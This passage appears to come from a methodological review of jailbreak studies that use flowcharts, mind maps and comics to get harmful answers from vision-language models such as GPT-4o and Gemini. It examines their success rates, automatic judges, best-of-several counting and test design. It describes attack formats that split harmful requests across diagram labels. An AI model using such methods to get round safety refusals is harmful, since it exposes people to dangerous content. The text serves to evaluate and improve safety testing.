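Chance can't explain the gap between success rates of 92.8% and 8%. The 95% confidence interval is about 84% to 97% for the higher rate, which comes from 70 requests, and about 3% to 19% for the lower rate, which comes from 50.

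### Versions, requests and drawings

The model version alone explains little of the spread in success rates. Li and colleagues got 69% and the mind-map study got at least 90% on the same version. *FC-Attack* used an earlier version and got much lower rates than either, although safety updates would normally lower rates over time. Zou and colleagues don't state their version, but their study appeared in July 2024, so they probably used the one from May.

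A success rate can depend heavily on the attack as well as the model. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same 313 harmful requests under several attacks, using the same judge throughout. The success rate was 0% for *FigStep* pictures, 28% for photo composites and 83% for an attack that encodes the words in the image. A 0% result for one attack therefore doesn't show that the model is safe.

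The quality of the drawing can change the result. Zou and colleagues built a dataset called Flow-JD, in which two PhD students drew flowcharts for 70 requests from AdvBench. An image generator, SDXL, drew flowcharts for all 520 requests. The table compares success rates for the 70 requests that have both kinds.

| Model | Hand-drawn (%) | Machine-drawn (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.8 | 17.1 |
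| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | 84.3 | 10.0 |
| MiniCPM-V2 | 80.0 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4V | 70.0 | 28.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 70.0 | 8.6 |
| Qwen-Chat-VL | 47.1 | 12.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 17.1 | 12.9 |

GPT-4o's rate differed by almost 76 percentage points between the two kinds of flowchart, although the requests, typed prompt and judge were the same. Image generators of that period often garbled lettering, so the model may have been unable to read many of the machine-drawn requests. A low success rate can mean that a model didn't understand the request, in which case the rate doesn't show whether it would have refused. Poor understanding may also explain LLaVA-1.5's 17.1% on the hand-drawn flowcharts. Zou and colleagues suggest that the commercial models had higher rates because they understood images better.

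The students chose their 70 requests by hand, but they don't seem to have picked unusually easy ones. With machine-drawn flowcharts, the success rate against GPT-4o was 17.1% on those 70 and 19.6% on all 520.

The typed prompt and the judge are bigger concerns. Zou and colleagues asked the model to describe the flowchart and add detail to the process it showed. A hand-drawn flowchart of a crime already contains harmful steps, so the judge may classify even a plain description of it as harmful. Their judge was a small text classifier trained on human judgements, and they report no human check of its verdicts on flowcharts. Some of the reported 92.8% success rate may therefore come from answers that mostly repeat the picture.

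Changing only the requests also changed the success rate. Li and colleagues' mind-map attack had a success rate against GPT-4o that was 13 percentage points lower with requests from SafeBench than with requests from AdvBench-M.

The typed prompts don't explain the ranking of the success rates in any simple way. *FC-Attack*'s persuasive text accompanied the lowest rates, while the mind-map study's prompt, refined by trial and error, probably helped it reach 90%. If researchers refine a prompt on the same requests they later test it on, the success rate will overstate how well the prompt works on new ones.

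### Counting any success out of several

*FC-Attack* tried three flowcharts on GPT-4o for each of 50 requests. The vertical flowchart succeeded for 4 requests, the horizontal one for 12 and the S-shaped one for 7, making 23 successes in 150 attempts (15.3%). At least one flowchart worked for 15 requests, so the combined rate was 30%, about twice the average for a single flowchart.

If the three results had been independent, the combined rate would have been about

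1 − (0.92 × 0.76 × 0.86) ≈ 40%.

The three flowcharts tended to succeed on the same requests, so trying all three raised the success rate less than it would have if their successes had been independent. On GPT-4o mini, where the overlap was almost complete, each flowchart succeeded on 8% of requests and at least one of the three succeeded on 10%. Across all seven models, the average success rate was 47.1% for a single flowchart and 58.6% for at least one of the three.

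The combined rate, which counts a success if any of the three flowcharts works, is useful for estimating exposure because a determined user can try all three. It is a poor basis for comparing attacks that had different numbers of attempts. On GPT-4o, the vertical flowchart alone did worse than three of the five rival attacks, which succeeded 14% to 18% of the time, while the combined rate for *FC-Attack* was higher than all five. The paper says that the combined version had the highest rate on both open and commercial models, but on GPT-4o mini it reached only 10% and a rival attack reached 36%.

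### Choosing which average to report

Li and colleagues report an average success rate of 66.4% on closed models. To get this figure, they took the best layout for each of the four models on AdvBench-M:

(69.0 + 73.6 + 52.3 + 70.8) / 4 ≈ 66.4%.

With a single layout, the average success rate was 62.6% for mind maps, 63.9% for radial diagrams and 65.6% for tables. Picking the best layout after seeing the results therefore added between 0.8 and 3.8 points. This effect is much smaller than in *FC-Attack* because Li and colleagues chose one layout per model rather than counting a request as successful if any layout worked.

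The choice of request set made more difference. The same calculation on SafeBench gives 58.7%. The paper's introduction gives approximately 60% for these models, which is a fairer summary of the two sets.

Results also vary slightly between runs, though this matters less. For what appears to be the same test of 70 mind maps on GPT-4o, the paper reports 46 successes in one place, 47 in another and 48 in a third.

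### How often the judge was wrong

Li and colleagues checked their judge, Llama Guard 3, against human labels on 70 answers. Llama Guard 3 labeled 47 answers as successes (67.1%), while people labeled 43 as successes (61.4%). The two agreed on 58 answers (82.9%).

The judge and the people disagreed on 12 answers, and the judge counted four more successes overall. It must therefore have counted eight answers as successes that the people did not, and missed four that the people did count.

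| | People: success | People: no success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 39 | 8 | 47 |
| Judge: no success | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| Total | 43 | 27 | 70 |

The two success rates are close partly because the errors cancel out. Of the 27 answers that people cleared, the judge counted eight (30%) as successes. With so few answers, the true share could plausibly be between 16% and 48%.

The 83% agreement is also less impressive than it seems, because a judge that called every answer a success would have agreed with people 61% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.63 here, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

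If the judge's error rates were the same everywhere, it would be possible to correct the published figures. Let s be the share of real successes that the judge counts and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts. A reported rate r then corresponds to a true rate of

(r − f) / (s − f).

With s = 39/43 and f = 8/27, GPT-4o's 69.0% on AdvBench-M becomes about 64%, and its 56.0% on SafeBench becomes about 43%. But the error rates can't be the same everywhere. If f were always about 30%, a model that refused every request would still score about 30%, yet GPT-4o scored 0% with the same judge on plainly typed AdvBench-M requests. The judge evidently classifies refusals correctly, and most of its false alarms are on answers that discuss a sensitive subject without giving the forbidden content. Diagrams tend to produce such answers, so correcting their scores requires human checks on the same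 mix of answers.

Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o mini as a judge on the same 70 answers, scoring harmfulness from 0 to 10. The success rate was 64.3% when scores of at least 4 counted as successes, and 57.1% when the cut-off was 5. With either cut-off, GPT-4o mini agreed with people slightly more often than Llama Guard 3 did. The paper's main results use Llama Guard 3, which gave a higher success rate than either cut-off.

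### Judges on harmful and harmless requests

Tan and colleagues did a much larger check in their study of comics, in which two people labelled each of 2,869 answers and a third settled disagreements. The kappa between the two labellers was 0.75, so even careful people disagree about some answers.

The researchers then compared these labels with a majority vote of several automatic judges. On harmful requests, the vote wrongly flagged 10.0% of harmless answers and missed 18.3% of harmful ones. It did much worse on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, where it wrongly flagged 23.4% and missed 42.2%.

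The automatic judges' errors matter more when requests are harmless, because few of the answers are harmful. Twenty models gave 1,435 answers to ten such requests. People judged 45 of the answers harmful, while the automatic judges flagged 352. The automatic judges missed 42.2% of the 45, so only about 26 of the 352 answers they flagged (7%) were harmful. A study that used these judges to test whether models misbehave on ordinary sensitive questions would find mostly false alarms.

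Counting any success out of several adds up the judge's mistakes as well as the attack's successes. Suppose a model never gives harmful content, the judge wrongly counts 10% of its answers, and the mistakes are independent. If researchers try each request in five formats, the model's combined success rate will be

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

The effect should be smaller for models that mostly refuse, because refusals are easier to judge. GPT-5 mini's combined rate for the harmful comics was only 18.5%.

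Chen and colleagues used a judge that first decides whether the model refused. If it didn't, the judge rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and convincing it is. An answer counts as a success if its average rating is at least 3. The researchers rescored some answers with a second judge, and the two judges' success rates differed by 2, 8, 18 and 10 percentage points in four versions of one attack. They treat a gap of about ten points as normal disagreement, and when a difference is no larger than that, they give more weight to its direction than its size.

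Using one judge throughout a study doesn't remove the problem, because the gap between judges varied from one image to another. A judge that is lenient towards one kind of answer can make one attack look more successful than another when they work equally well. This is another reason to be cautious about the 8.6-point difference between Li and colleagues' typed outlines and mind maps.

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge, although it comes from the same company as GPT-4o, one of the models they tested. To check for favouritism, they rescored GPT-4o's answers with a judge from outside OpenAI. Success rates for four kinds of image rose from 0% to between 5% and 10%, and the range for photo composites changed from 19–27% to 19–40%. The second judge judged GPT-4o somewhat more harshly, but still found that it resisted those four kinds of image. *FC-Attack* used GPT-4o to judge its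 own answers and reports no comparison with human labels.

A person also labelled 250 of Chen and colleagues' answers and agreed with the judge on 80%, with a kappa of 0.59. The researchers chose many borderline answers for this check, so agreement on an ordinary sample would probably be higher. Applying the human labels to the full results would have changed the success rates by −3.4 to +7.2 points, without reversing the main comparisons.

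The model's answers also vary. When Gemma 3 4B received the same input twice, the verdict changed in 10% to 12% of cases. One answer is therefore weak evidence of what the model would usually do with that request, but the variation matters less for an average over hundreds of requests.

### What a success is worth

Suppose a teacher asks three models for a watering plan for the school garden. The first plan is to water regularly, and more often in hot weather. The second gives litres and days for each bed. The third is just as precise, but its amounts would drown the seedlings. A judge that checks only whether the model addressed the request would count all three as successes, and one that also rewards detail would count the second and third. Only someone who knows about gardening could tell which plan works.

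None of the four diagram studies reports checking whether the harmful instructions the models gave would work. Two GPT-4o answers that Li and colleagues print as successes describe their subjects broadly and give few usable details, although the paper shortens both. A printed answer from Gemini 2.0 Flash is more specific. Even under the mind-map study's stricter rule, an answer could match the request and still be wrong.

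Li and colleagues' harmfulness scores were only loosely related to success rates. For tables based on AdvBench-M, InternVL3-9B had a success rate of 92.1% and an average harmfulness score of 5.4 out of 10. GPT-4o had a lower success rate of 69.0% but a slightly higher score of 5.6. GPT-4o's success rate was lower for SafeBench mind maps than for AdvBench-M ones, but its score was higher, at 6.3 compared with 5.3.

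The scores don't measure practical value. Li and colleagues told the scoring model to give high marks to relevant, detailed answers even if the content was fictional or wouldn't work. GPT-4o's average score stayed between 5.2 and 5.6 as the word limit for the entry under each heading rose tenfold.

The accuracy of a model's harmful answer matters most when the answer gives instructions. A message written to humiliate someone can do harm without containing any correct facts, and a false article can do harm because it is false. A vague answer can also matter to a developer, because it shows that the model complied with a request it should have refused. The published success rates are therefore better evidence of how often refusals fail than of how much an attacker gains.

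### Evidence on newer models

A success rate measured on GPT-4o in 2024 can't stand in for one measured today, because refusal rates can change greatly between models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. It attributes the improvement partly to new safety training and says that it also holds over longer sessions. These tests concern one kind of harm, so they don't give a success rate for diagrams.

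Other developers' models may behave quite differently. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers seven models and combines standard tests with known jailbreaks. In its text-only attacks, GPT-5.2 had a worst-case safety score of 82%, compared with 12% for Doubao 1.8 and 4% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The models often resisted fixed jailbreak templates but were highly vulnerable to attacks that broke a harmful goal into parts over several turns. A diagram that splits a request across labels similarly divides it into parts, but in a single turn, and success with one method doesn't guarantee success with the other.

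The closest evidence on how newer models respond to images comes from Tan and colleagues' comics, in which the model is also asked to supply missing content. The table shows the share of 200 harmful requests that succeeded.

| Model | Typed plainly (%) | Best single comic format (%) | Any comic format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.0 | 78.5 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.0 | 55.5 | 78.0 |
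| GPT-5.1 | 6.5 | 26.0 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.5 | 12.0 | 18.5 |

Completion tasks still got harmful answers from models released well after GPT-4o, at least according to automatic judges. A ten-point disagreement between judges is too small to explain the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. But the pictures may contribute little to the result. When Tan and colleagues presented the same stories as text, much of the effect remained, and on some models the text worked as well as the comic or better.

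### What a sound test would fix in advance

Many of these problems arise because researchers can make choices after seeing some of the results. A sound test of structured images would settle the following points before collecting any answers:

- The exact model version, its settings and any safety filters around it. The records should separate the model's own refusals from blocks by the provider, which produced a misleading 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chen and colleagues' study.
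- The requests, with one set for developing the diagrams and typed prompts and another for the final test.
- The forms of each request. These would include a typed sentence, a picture of that sentence, a typed outline, the same outline with a blank image attached, and the diagram. The accompanying text should be as similar as possible in each.
- A harmless counterpart for every harmful diagram, such as the garden map, to measure over-refusal in the same layout.
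- The number of attempts and the rule for combining them. The rate for a single attempt should appear beside any combined rate.
- The judge and its cut-off, with human labels for a random sample from every form of request. The people labelling the answers shouldn't know which form produced them.
- Separate counts for refusals, misunderstandings, harmless answers and harmful ones. For instructions, a specialist should also check a sample for accuracy.
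- The main comparison and the number of requests it needs.

Detecting small differences in success rates takes larger studies than most of those on diagrams. Chen and colleagues estimate that with 313 requests they could reliably detect differences of about 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference in a repeat of their test, they would need 830 requests, each tried in both forms. Li and colleagues used 70 requests to compare typed outlines with mind maps.
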